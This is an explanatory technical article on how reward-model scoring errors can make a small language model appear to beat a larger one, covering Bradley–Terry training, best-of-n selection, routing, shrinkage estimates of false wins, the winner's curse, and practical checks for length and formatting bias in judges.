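# Reward-model error and the reversal of model rankings

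## Reward models, best-of-n selection and routing

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use it in place of those people because it is faster and cheaper. They use its scores to train chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, rank language models, and help decide which model should handle a query. Some errors in the scores make a small, cheap model appear to beat a large one on queries where the large one is better. Other wins by the small model are genuine, and it is impossible to tell which are which from the score alone.

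In an invented example, a user asks two language models: "My sourdough comes out dense. What should I change first?" One model has 8 billion parameters and the other has 70 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its running cost. The 8B model answers in three sentences, advising the user to let the dough rise longer before shaping, until it has grown by about half. The 70B model lists nine possible causes, from flour protein to oven temperature, and puts rising time fourth. A reward model scores the short answer 1.9 and the long one 1.2. The 70B model scores higher on most other queries.

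A query like this is a reversal, where the model that is worse on average gets the higher score. The reversal is real if true quality agrees with the score and apparent if it doesn't. True quality is whatever the score is meant to track, which is correctness for a maths problem and, here, probably what people who bake would prefer on reflection. The difference between 1.9 and 1.2 may show very little because of where the scores come from.

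### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers collect prompts, have a language model write two or more answers to each, and ask people which answer they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons than prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the choices a reward model learns from are noisy.

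The reward model itself typically starts out as a language model. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the choices people made, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

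$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The $r$ values are the scores. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the rater actually made:

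$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.40 if the model scores the chosen answer 0.7 above the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.10 if the rejected answer is 0.7 ahead. Pairs in the wrong order, like the last one, affect the parameters most.

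The sourdough gap is also 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67. Taken at face value, the two scores imply that about two in three raters would prefer the 8B model's answer. That is a much weaker claim than "the 8B model's answer is better". The preference is also only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a training pair is often just the better of the alternatives shown, and both may be wrong.

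### What the loss leaves open

The two scores enter the loss only through their difference, and both belong to the same prompt. Suppose somebody adds to every score an amount $C(x)$ that may change from prompt to prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then

$$r'(x, y_c) - r'(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + C(x) - r(x, y_r) - C(x) = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r).$$

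The offset changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss, so same-prompt comparisons cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$, however many are collected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) places all reward functions that differ by such an offset in one equivalence class.

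An arbitrary amount in every score sounds alarming to anyone who compares models by score. For reversals it is harmless. Let the offset on the sourdough prompt be 5: the scores become 6.9 and 6.2, and the gap is still 0.7. If each model answers the prompt a hundred times, both averages rise by 5. A ranking that averages over many prompts is safe too, provided both models answered the same prompts and each prompt counts equally for both. To turn a large model's win into a loss, an error has to depend on the answer or on the model that wrote it. A scorer with a taste for terse prose that adds 0.5 to the 8B model's answers and nothing to the 70B model's would do it, and averaging over more answers would not help. (A scorer is any reward model or automatic test that rates answers, or a judge, meaning a general language model that somebody prompts to compare or grade them.)

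The offset matters when scores from different prompts are compared. If an answer about sourdough scores 1.9 and an answer about tax scores 0.4, the tax answer isn't necessarily worse. A rule such as "call the 70B model whenever the 8B model's answer scores below 1" is unreliable for the same reason. Combining scores from several reward models has the same problem, since each model may have its own $C(x)$. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median or minimum of the scores is then meaningless, so they add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted all scores by the same constant so that human-written answers averaged zero, which doesn't change the differences between prompts. Labels comparing answers to different prompts could also align the offsets, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based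 Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such labels improve reward models, especially when the answers to a single prompt are very similar.

In practice the offset may vary less between prompts than the algebra allows. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, could predict a good part of a model's average score on a prompt from the prompt alone, which would not work if reward models added a random amount for each prompt. They speculate that training sets with many prompts and few answers per prompt push a reward model towards one common scale.

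Because the offset cancels, the gap between two scores on the same prompt is the right kind of quantity to look at, but the reward model may still estimate that gap poorly for these two particular models. Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe reward models as tools for ranking answers from a single model, and most of OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons did come from its own fine-tuned models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores support meaningful comparisons between items only when similar training comparisons connect them. The training data may have included few pairings like a short answer from an 8B model and a long one from a 70B model.

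### Expected reward, best-of-n and routing

Language models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt yields a different answer, and a different score, each time. This variation is sampling noise, and it shrinks as one averages over more answers. The quantity that the average approaches is the expected reward of model $\pi$ on prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, Y)\big].$$

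Hasanaliyev and colleagues estimate a model's expected reward on a prompt by sampling 32 answers and taking the mean score. Suppose the same procedure, applied to the sourdough question, gives a mean of 1.1 for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 70B model, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for each. The 70B model is now ahead, and the original scores were a lucky draw for the 8B model (1.9) and a slightly unlucky one for the 70B model (1.2). If the scores follow a bell curve, the 8B model outscores the 70B model in about 32% of single pairings on this prompt, although its expected reward is lower.

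Hasanaliyev and colleagues show a guarantee in the other direction. If both models' scores have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (a number here, not the logistic function), and one model's expected reward is higher by $\Delta$, then that model wins a single pairing with probability at least $1 - e^{-\Delta^2 / 4\sigma^2}$. This bound is 89% for a lead of three standard deviations but only 11% for the sourdough lead of 0.4, where the actual probability under a bell curve is 68%. The bound is therefore nearly uninformative for small gaps, where most reversals are likely to occur.

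A model with a higher expected reward can still give the lower-scoring answer most of the time. If a model scores 0 on nine answers out of ten and 20 on the tenth, its expected reward is 2, but it loses nine times in ten to a model that always scores 1.5. Hasanaliyev and colleagues raise this possibility as a limitation of their method, and it applies to anyone who assumes that a high expected reward means the typical answer is good.

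Best-of-n selection makes use of the spread. The system samples $n$ answers to one prompt, scores them all and returns the highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_k \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} r(x, y_k).$$

The language model doesn't change. The user pays for $n$ answers and sees one. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. With the invented figures, the best of eight answers from the 8B model scores about 1.95 on average, above the 70B model's mean of 1.5.

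A router uses the query to choose which model will answer, before any answer is generated. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes the aim as balancing accuracy and efficiency. *Routing to the Expert* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contrasts routing with generating an answer from every candidate model and using a reward model to pick one. With the paper's six candidates, that method requires generating six full answers per query, while routing requires one answer plus a small overhead.

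A router that cares about cost can send each query to the model with the largest value of

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_{\pi_i}(x) - \lambda\, c(i),$$

where the hat marks a prediction, $c(i)$ is the cost of model $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Say the extra cost of the 70B model counts as 0.5 points of reward. Its lead on the sourdough question is only 0.4, so the query goes to the 8B model, and correctly so on these terms, even though the prediction has the 8B model behind. A query that a router sends to the small model is therefore not yet a query that the small model won.

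Researchers often compare a router with an oracle router, a hypothetical one that always picks the model with the highest measured score on each query. This comparison requires scores from every model on every query. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) notes that a deployed system typically calls one model per query, so the other models' results stay unknown. Researchers can see reversals in test sets where all the models have answered.

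### Four meanings of "the small model won"

The sentence "the 8B model won on this query" can mean at least four different things. Below, $S$ is the small model, $L$ is the large one, and $q$ is true quality.

| Claim | Condition | On the sourdough query |
|---|---|---|
| One answer beat one answer | $r(x, y_S) > r(x, y_L)$ | True: 1.9 against 1.2 |
| Expected reward is higher | $\mathrm{ER}_S(x) > \mathrm{ER}_L(x)$ | False: 1.1 against 1.5 |
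| Best of n beat one answer | $\max_k r(x, y_S^{(k)}) > r(x, y_L)$ | True about three times in four, for n = 8 |
| True quality is higher | $q_S(x) > q_L(x)$ | Unknown |

A win in a single pairing is weak evidence that a model has higher expected reward, because luck can produce it. A best-of-n win is even weaker evidence, because the small model had eight attempts and the large model had one, so the small model can win most such contests even if its average answer is worse. Scores alone can't establish which model's answers are truly better, however many answers are scored, because more samples remove luck from the comparison but not the scorer's bias. How often that bias and the noise around it produce a false reversal depends on how large they are relative to the true gap between the models.

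True quality can mean the quality of particular answers or of the models' answers in general, and which one matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two finished answers cares about those two texts and can ignore both models' averages. Someone setting up a router needs the small model to be better, or at least good enough for its price, on answers it hasn't written yet. For a service that plans to sample eight answers and show one, the quality of the selected answer matters, as does the cost of generating the other seven.

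### How a small model can really win

Some reversals are real, and specialisation is their most obvious source. A small model trained mainly on code can answer questions about a programming library more accurately than a large general model can. Lu and colleagues build their router on the stronger assumption that each model in a pool beats all the others on some set of queries, even if it was designed as a generalist. But their candidates all had 13 billion parameters, so they applied this assumption only to models that differed in training, not size. A 70B model has more capacity to do many things well, and a small specialist could beat it on only a narrow range of queries.

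Needless length is another source, and the sourdough answers may be an example. The baker asked what to change *first*, so three sentences naming the most likely cause are a better reply than an accurate list of nine causes with the most likely one in fourth place. But a scorer with a blanket preference for short answers would produce the same pair of scores. Somebody has to read the answers, or ask people who bake, to tell which explanation is right.

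A small model's ordinary answer can also be truly better by chance, when a large model misreads a question or makes an arithmetic slip that it would avoid nine times out of ten. Someone choosing between those two answers should take the small model's. But the result is almost no use to a router, because the next person who asks the same question will get a new answer from whichever model the router picks.

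## Estimating how often reward error reverses a comparison

We can make a first estimate of how many reversals are false from three numbers: the large model's average lead, how much its lead varies from query to query, and the typical size of the error in the scores. The calculation is simple if the leads and the errors both follow bell curves. The numbers in the worked example are invented, like those for the sourdough question.

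Let $D$ be the true gap on a query, meaning the large model's expected quality minus the small model's, in reward-model points. Across queries, $D$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu = 1$ and standard deviation $s = 1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters would prefer the large model's answer. Nobody observes $D$ directly. The scores give a measured gap

$$M = D + E,$$

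where the error $E$ is independent of $D$ and follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $e = 1.5$. A negative gap puts the small model ahead.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses true reward plus independent noise as its simplest toy example of a flawed reward model's score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues make the same assumption to calculate how often scores and true quality agree on which of two answers is better. They draw both answers from the same distribution, so neither side has an average lead. Here the large model does have an average lead, which changes the results considerably.

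### Counting the false wins

The small model is truly better when $D$ is below zero, which is one standard deviation below the mean. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$,

$$P(D < 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 1}{1}\right) = \Phi(-1) = 0.159.$$

The variances of independent quantities add, so the measured gap has variance $1^2 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$ and standard deviation 1.80. Its mean is still 1. The small model therefore appears better with probability

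$$P(M < 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0 - 1}{1.80}\right) = \Phi(-0.555) = 0.290.$$

So it is better on 16% of queries and looks better on 29%. To find the overlap, take each true gap $d$ below zero and ask how often the error leaves the measured gap below zero too. That happens when $E < -d$, with probability $\Phi(-d/1.5)$. Weighting by how common each $d$ is, with $\varphi$ for the height of the standard bell curve,

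$$P(D < 0,\ M < 0) = \int_{-\infty}^{0} \varphi(d - 1)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{1.5}\right) \mathrm{d}d \approx 0.100.$$

Out of 1,000 queries, the small model appears to win 290, but about 190 of those wins are false and only about 100 (35%) are real. The small model is also better on 59 other queries that the scores don't show as wins.

The errors favour neither model, but the large model is truly ahead on 841 queries and the small model on 159, so errors overturn more of the large model's wins. As a result, most of the small model's apparent wins are false, even though the scores pick the right winner on 75% of all queries. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of reversals.

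### Discounting a measured lead

A bigger measured lead is better evidence, and the same model shows how much better. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $D$ after a measured gap $m$ is proportional to the density of $D$ beforehand times the density of the error that would have produced $m$:

$$p(d \mid m) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d - \mu)^2}{2s^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{(m - d)^2}{2e^2}\right).$$

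The exponent is quadratic in $d$, so the result is another bell curve. Completing the square gives its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid M = m] = \frac{e^2 \mu + s^2 m}{s^2 + e^2} = \mu + b\,(m - \mu), \qquad b = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

This is the shrinkage formula. The best estimate starts at the average gap $\mu$ and moves only a fraction $b$ of the way towards the measurement. Here $b = 1/3.25 = 0.31$. If the small model scores 1 point higher, then $m = -1$ and

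$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid M = -1] = 1 + 0.3077 \times (-1 - 1) = 0.38.$$

The large model is still expected to be better, by about 0.38 points. The standard deviation of this estimate is $\sqrt{s^2e^2/(s^2+e^2)} = 0.83$, so the chance that the small model is truly better on this query is $\Phi(-0.38/0.83)$, or about 32%.

Setting the estimate to zero gives the break-even gap:

$$m^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2} = -2.25.$$

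The small model has to lead by 2.25 points before it is as likely as not to be better, and it leads by that much on only 3.6% of queries. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, arrive at the same threshold for a different decision. They study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. If most rewrites do harm, a rewrite should have to win by a margin that grows with the noise in the test scores and shrinks as the rewrites differ more in true effect.

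In the invented example, always using the answer from whichever model scored higher lowers average true quality by 0.10 points per query compared with using the large model every time. With perfect scores, the same rule would raise it by 0.08 points. Switching to the small model only when its measured lead exceeds the 2.25 threshold raises quality by less than 0.01 points, so with errors this large, switching hardly improves quality, although it may save money. If the large model's extra cost counts as 0.5 points, as in the sourdough example, switching is justified once the expected quality gap falls to 0.5 points, which happens when the small model's measured lead is about 0.63.

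The discount can vary from case to case. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving prompts, applies the formula with a separate $b$ for each candidate, based on that candidate's standard error. Model comparisons could use the same refinement. A lead of 1 point means more on a query whose answers all score within 0.2 of each other than on one whose answers spread over 3 points.

### Sampling noise and scorer bias

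The error of 1.5 has two parts that behave differently when somebody collects more answers. Say that sampling noise contributes a standard deviation of 1.2 to the gap between one answer from each model, and that persistent scorer error contributes 0.9. Independent errors combine by their squares:

$$1.2^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25 = 1.5^2.$$

The persistent part of the error varies from query to query but is the same for every pair of answers to one query. For example, the reward model might undervalue the large model's worked solutions on one maths problem and overvalue them on the next.

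With $k$ answers per model, the error variance is $1.44/k + 0.81$. For $k = 32$, the number that Hasanaliyev and colleagues used, it is $0.045 + 0.81 = 0.855$, and

$$P(M < 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.855}}\right) = \Phi(-0.734) = 0.231.$$

Apparent wins fall only from 29% to about 23%, still above the true figure of 16%. Because of the scorer's error, they would be 22.9% even with an unlimited number of answers.

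Averaging helps more than this count suggests. It raises the share of apparent wins that are real from 35% to 47% and lowers the break-even lead from 2.25 to 0.86. A lead of 1 is therefore enough to favour the small model when comparing two averages, but not when comparing two single answers.

How much averaging helps depends on which part is larger. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates sampling noise from differences between questions on tests that mark each answer right or wrong, and finds that sampling noise is usually larger. On a set of 500 maths problems, the gap between two models typically varied less than half as much across questions as it did through resampling. The balance also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. On a code-reasoning test, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and differences between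 questions were larger at 0.2. Noise is therefore best measured at the deployed system's temperature. Wang's tests don't measure scorer bias, however, so they can't show whether 0.9 is realistic for a reward model.

Calling the whole 1.2 an error also assumes that the aim is to compare expected quality. When the aim is to choose between two finished answers, the error is only the part of the score difference that doesn't reflect a difference in their quality.

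So far the errors have favoured neither model on average. Now return to one answer per model, and let the scorer add 0.5 to every answer from the small model, like the earlier scorer with a taste for terse prose. The mean measured gap falls to 0.5, and

$$P(M < 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{1.80}\right) = \Phi(-0.277) = 0.391.$$

The small model now appears to win about 39% of queries and is still better on 16%. Averaging makes little difference to this:

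| Case | Small model appears better | Of those wins, real | Break-even lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per model | 29% | 35% | 2.25 |
| 32 answers per model | 23% | 47% | 0.86 |
| One answer, bias of 0.5 | 39% | 30% | 2.75 |
| 32 answers, bias of 0.5 | 36% | 37% | 1.36 |

A constant bias is easy to remove once its size is known, here by adding 0.5 to each measured gap. The query-by-query error of 0.9 is harder to remove because its sign on any particular query is unknown.

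### Why the highest of several scores is too high

People usually look at the small model's wins, or at the best of several answers, rather than at comparisons picked at random. This selection favours answers that the reward model scored too high. In the original example, the small model leads by an average of 1.13 points across its apparent wins, but the large model is truly better by an average of 0.34 points on those same queries.

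The effect grows with the number of candidates. Let $a_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. For two draws, the larger equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average has mean zero and the distance has mean $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, so $a_2 = 1/\sqrt{\pi} = 0.56$. For larger $n$,

$$a_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, \mathrm{d}z,$$

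which a computer can evaluate. The common approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ is too high in this range. It gives 2.35 for $n = 16$, where the correct value is 1.77.

Suppose the candidates' true qualities have standard deviation 1 and the errors in their scores have standard deviation 1.5. The winner's score is then $1.80\,a_n$ above the average candidate's, and by the shrinkage formula only a fraction $b = 0.31$ of that difference is true quality.

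| Candidates, $n$ | Expected maximum, $a_n$ | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 2.12 | 3.82 | 1.17 |

Each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate of its quality before selection. The highest score is biased upward because the winner is, on average, both better than the other candidates and luckier in its scoring error. Selection still helps here, since the winner of 16 is about 1 point better than average, but its score overstates that advantage by 2.2 points. The same inflation affects the score of the best of $n$ answers from a small model and the reported quality of an oracle router.

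Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang measured it by scoring rewritten instructions on a few test items and again on hundreds of others. With 16 items, the winning rewrite's advantage on the other items was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured advantages by a factor estimated from item-by-item results cut the average overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a method for drawing valid conclusions about a winner under any dependence between the candidates. No correction adds information, though, and in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), nearly tied models stay hard to rank even after an adjustment reduces the inflation in a leaderboard's top score.

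When several small models are compared with the same answer from a large model, the comparisons are not independent. If the reward model happens to undervalue that answer, all the small models may appear to win. Four wins against one such answer are much weaker evidence than four wins against four separate answers. Hu and Tang include an error term shared by all their candidate rewrites, because each rewrite competes with the same current instruction.

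### When the assumptions fail

Under the normal model, a bigger measured lead for the small model is always stronger evidence that it is better. This stops being true if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, as they might be if the reward model occasionally gives absurd scores to odd formatting. Suppose that on one query in fifty the error has standard deviation 10 instead of 1.5. After a measured lead of 3, the small model is still expected to be better, by about 0.19. After a lead of 6, the large model is expected to be better, by about 0.60, because a lead that big is more likely to come from one of the absurd scores.

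Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, then answers chosen for ever higher scores end up no better than average. If independent errors instead have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. The reward models they examined seem fairly safe from this failure. Scores from one 7-billion-parameter reward model on 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it, because they observed only the scores, not the errors themselves.

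Independence is the weaker assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. One plausible way is that a reward model can't follow the difficult reasoning on which a large model earns its biggest leads. It then undervalues the large model most where the true gap is widest, so that error and true gap have a negative correlation $\rho$. The fraction to keep becomes

$$b = \frac{s^2 + \rho s e}{s^2 + e^2 + 2\rho s e}.$$

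With $\rho = -0.5$, $b$ drops from 0.31 to 0.14, and the small model needs a measured lead of 6 to break even. If $\rho$ is below $-s/e$, which is $-0.67$ here, $b$ is negative and a bigger measured lead for the small model is evidence against it. A positive correlation lowers the break-even lead, to 1.7 at $\rho = 0.5$.

Experiments have found failures that independent normal errors can't explain. With such errors, choosing answers with higher scores can only raise expected quality, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true reward eventually fell as selection pushed the scores up. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the truth for judging the others. Heavier best-of-n selection did almost no harm when one of the models was the truth, but when another was, it lowered true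 reward for nearly all of the models used to select answers.

Errors can also depend on the combination of model and query type, which a single average hides. Suppose the average bias of 0.5 points towards the small model comes entirely from coding questions, which make up a quarter of the total and have a bias of 2 points. The small model still appears to win about 39% of all queries, but it now appears to win 71% of coding questions, while its true share of those is still 16%. Someone could easily conclude from these results that the small model is a coding specialist. Bias estimates also don't transfer between models, since another 8B model may write in a style that the reward model scores lower. Each pair of models needs its own estimate, and so does each type of query that will be treated separately.

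### Estimating the inputs

The noise figures come from repeated samples. For each query, we score $k$ answers from each model and compute the variance of each model's scores. We average these variances over the queries and add the two models' averages, which gives 1.44 in the invented example. We then compute the average gap between the two models' scores on each query and take the variance of those averages across queries. The averages still contain sampling noise, so we subtract $1.44/k$, which leaves 1.81.

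Measuring the noise takes far fewer answers than averaging it away. If the scores are roughly normal, four answers per model on 500 queries estimate the 1.44 to within about 5%. The variances need to be computed within each query, because comparing the totals of whole runs wastes most of the data. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

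Scores alone don't show how much of a gap is real and how much is persistent error. The variance of 1.81 is the sum of 1.00 from the true gap and 0.81 from the persistent error, but any other split with the same total would produce identical scores. Similarly, a measured average gap of 0.5 could come from a true lead of 1 with a bias of 0.5 against the leading model, or from a true lead of 0.5 with no bias.

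Separating them takes human labels on a random sample of queries, including ones that the large model appears to win. For each query, raters compare fresh answers from the two models without knowing which model wrote which. If they rate the gap on the reward model's scale, three results follow:

- The average human gap minus the average measured gap is the constant bias towards the small model.
- The covariance between the human and measured gaps across queries estimates $s^2$, provided that both the raters' errors and the scorer's errors are independent of the true gap and of each other.
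- Subtracting $s^2$ from the 1.81 leaves the variance of the persistent error.

A small set of labelled queries gives only a rough estimate of the bias. If each human rating has an error with standard deviation 1, and the measured gaps are averages over 32 answers, then 50 labelled queries estimate the bias to within about 0.4, which is barely enough to detect the bias of 0.5. With 200, the estimate is within about 0.2.

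If raters only say which answer they prefer, the break-even lead can still be estimated by fitting a logistic curve for the chance that a rater prefers the large model's answer, given the measured gap. The break-even lead is the gap at which the curve crosses 50%. This method needs fewer assumptions than the formula, because a constant bias or an error correlated with quality only moves the crossing point. Each measured gap should be averaged over as many answers as the final decision will use, because the break-even lead for single answers is different.

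A published accuracy figure can stand in for labels as a first guess. When neither side has an average lead, the normal model says that scores and true quality agree on the winner with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s}{e}\right).$$

An accuracy of 75% then implies errors as large as the true differences, and 69% implies errors 1.5 times as large. But benchmark pairs may be easier or harder to rank than the two models being compared. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results when used to select answers.

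The most direct check is to have raters label a random sample of the small model's apparent wins. If they judge 35 out of 100 to be real, the estimated share of real wins is 35%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Rating mistakes push this estimate towards 50%. Raters who are wrong on one pair in five would report about 41% when the true share is 35%.

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, used repeated runs and hand labels to estimate how often the largest size of BERT, an early language model, was really worse than the smallest. They trained 50 copies each of several sizes to classify text. To estimate how many apparent reversals luck alone would produce, they made two mixed groups, each with half of the small copies and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups was due to luck. On a test of whether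 one sentence follows from another, the largest size was less accurate by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of items, while the mixed groups differed by that much in one direction on only 0.35%. Subtracting gives a lower bound of about 3.9% for real reversals, without assuming a normal distribution. The same split works for sampled answers that are either right or wrong.

The subtraction removes reversals caused by chance but not those caused by mistakes in the answer key, so one author checked labels by hand without knowing which items were reversals. The labels were clearly correct for 66% of the most extreme reversals and 86% of the ordinary items. This difference is what one would expect if scoring errors cause some reversals. Even after an adjustment for incorrect labels, there were more reversals than chance could explain.

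## Checking whether a smaller model's win is real

The estimates in the previous section describe many queries at once. In the invented example, about 65% of the small model's apparent wins are false, but that figure doesn't identify which ones. The six checks below, ordered from least to most effort, can help determine whether a particular win is real.

| Check | Cost | Error it exposes | What it cannot show |
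|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more answers from both models | A few dozen answers and scores | Luck in the draw | Errors the scorer makes every time |
| Leave out the answers that revealed the win | Almost nothing extra | Inflation from selection | Scorer errors that made the query stand out |
| Equalise length and formatting | A rewrite of each answer and new scores | A taste for long or formatted text | Whether readers share that taste |
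| Remove or change the question | One or two more rounds of scoring | Scores that ignore what the user asked | Whether the answer is right |
| Use a scorer of different origin | A second scorer, possibly a slow one | A preference for one model family | Tastes that the scorers share |
| Check against a fact, a test or a person | A known answer, a working test or raters' time | Most of what is left | Mistakes in the answer key, the test or the rating |

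### More answers, and new ones

In the invented example, the gap between two single answers has a standard deviation of 1.2 from sampling noise. Averaging eight answers per model reduces this to 0.42, and averaging 32 reduces it to 0.21. If the small model still leads by 0.9 over 32 answers each, the lead is probably not due to luck, but the scorer may be wrong about all 32 in the same way.

A win from a single run is much weaker evidence. When Zhong and colleagues compared one run each of two sizes of BERT, the larger model was wrong and the smaller one right on 4.5% of items, but many of those errors would not recur in a second run.

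Judges also add randomness. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed data from Laurito and colleagues, who had five language models choose between descriptions written by people and by models. When GPT-3.5 chose between human film summaries and GPT-4's, it picked GPT-4's 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs. In the runs that recorded the order of the texts, the typical judge decided about 40% of items by position alone, picking the first text (or the second) in both orders. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five newer judges that compared identical answers. Asking a judge in both orders is still worthwhile because it takes only one extra call.

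The new answers should replace the ones that revealed the win, not join them, because the winner's curse inflates the original lead. In the invented example, that lead averages 1.13 points across the small model's apparent wins. Sampling noise makes up 1.44 of the measured gap's variance of 3.25, and the remaining 1.81 carries over to new answers. The expected gap on new answers is therefore

$$1 + \frac{1.81}{3.25}\,(-1.13 - 1) = -0.19.$$

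On new answers, the small model's average scored lead falls from 1.13 to 0.19, but the large model is truly ahead by 0.34 on these queries. The scorer's persistent errors account for the 0.53 difference between the scored and true results. These errors helped put the queries on the list of wins, and they affect the new answers' scores just as they did the old ones.

Neither check matters to someone who only has to choose between two finished answers. The remaining checks apply to those two answers as well as to the models' answers in general.

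### Length and formatting

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes four surface features that can raise a reward model's score: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Counting them takes seconds and shows whether two answers differ enough in presentation to need this check.

Formatting can have a large effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The reward models and judges favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, their choices differed from people's on more than half of the pairs.

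Soumik measured two of these preferences in five judges, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The formatting pairs gave the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. In the length pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the other, so zero means no preference.

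| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People might find markdown easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the difference is large for most of the judges.

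The length results are less certain. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28 either way, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the longer versions, so the two Gemini judges may have picked them for their prose as well as their length. In 25 other pairs, one answer was complete and the other was a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favour padding can detect missing content.

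One can check a particular win by having a separate model rewrite both answers as plain text of similar length, then scoring them again. Doing this twice is safer, once by cutting the long answer and once by expanding the short one, and confirming each time that the rewrites kept the facts. Instructions to the judge are a weaker remedy. When Soumik told judges to reason step by step, the formatting score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

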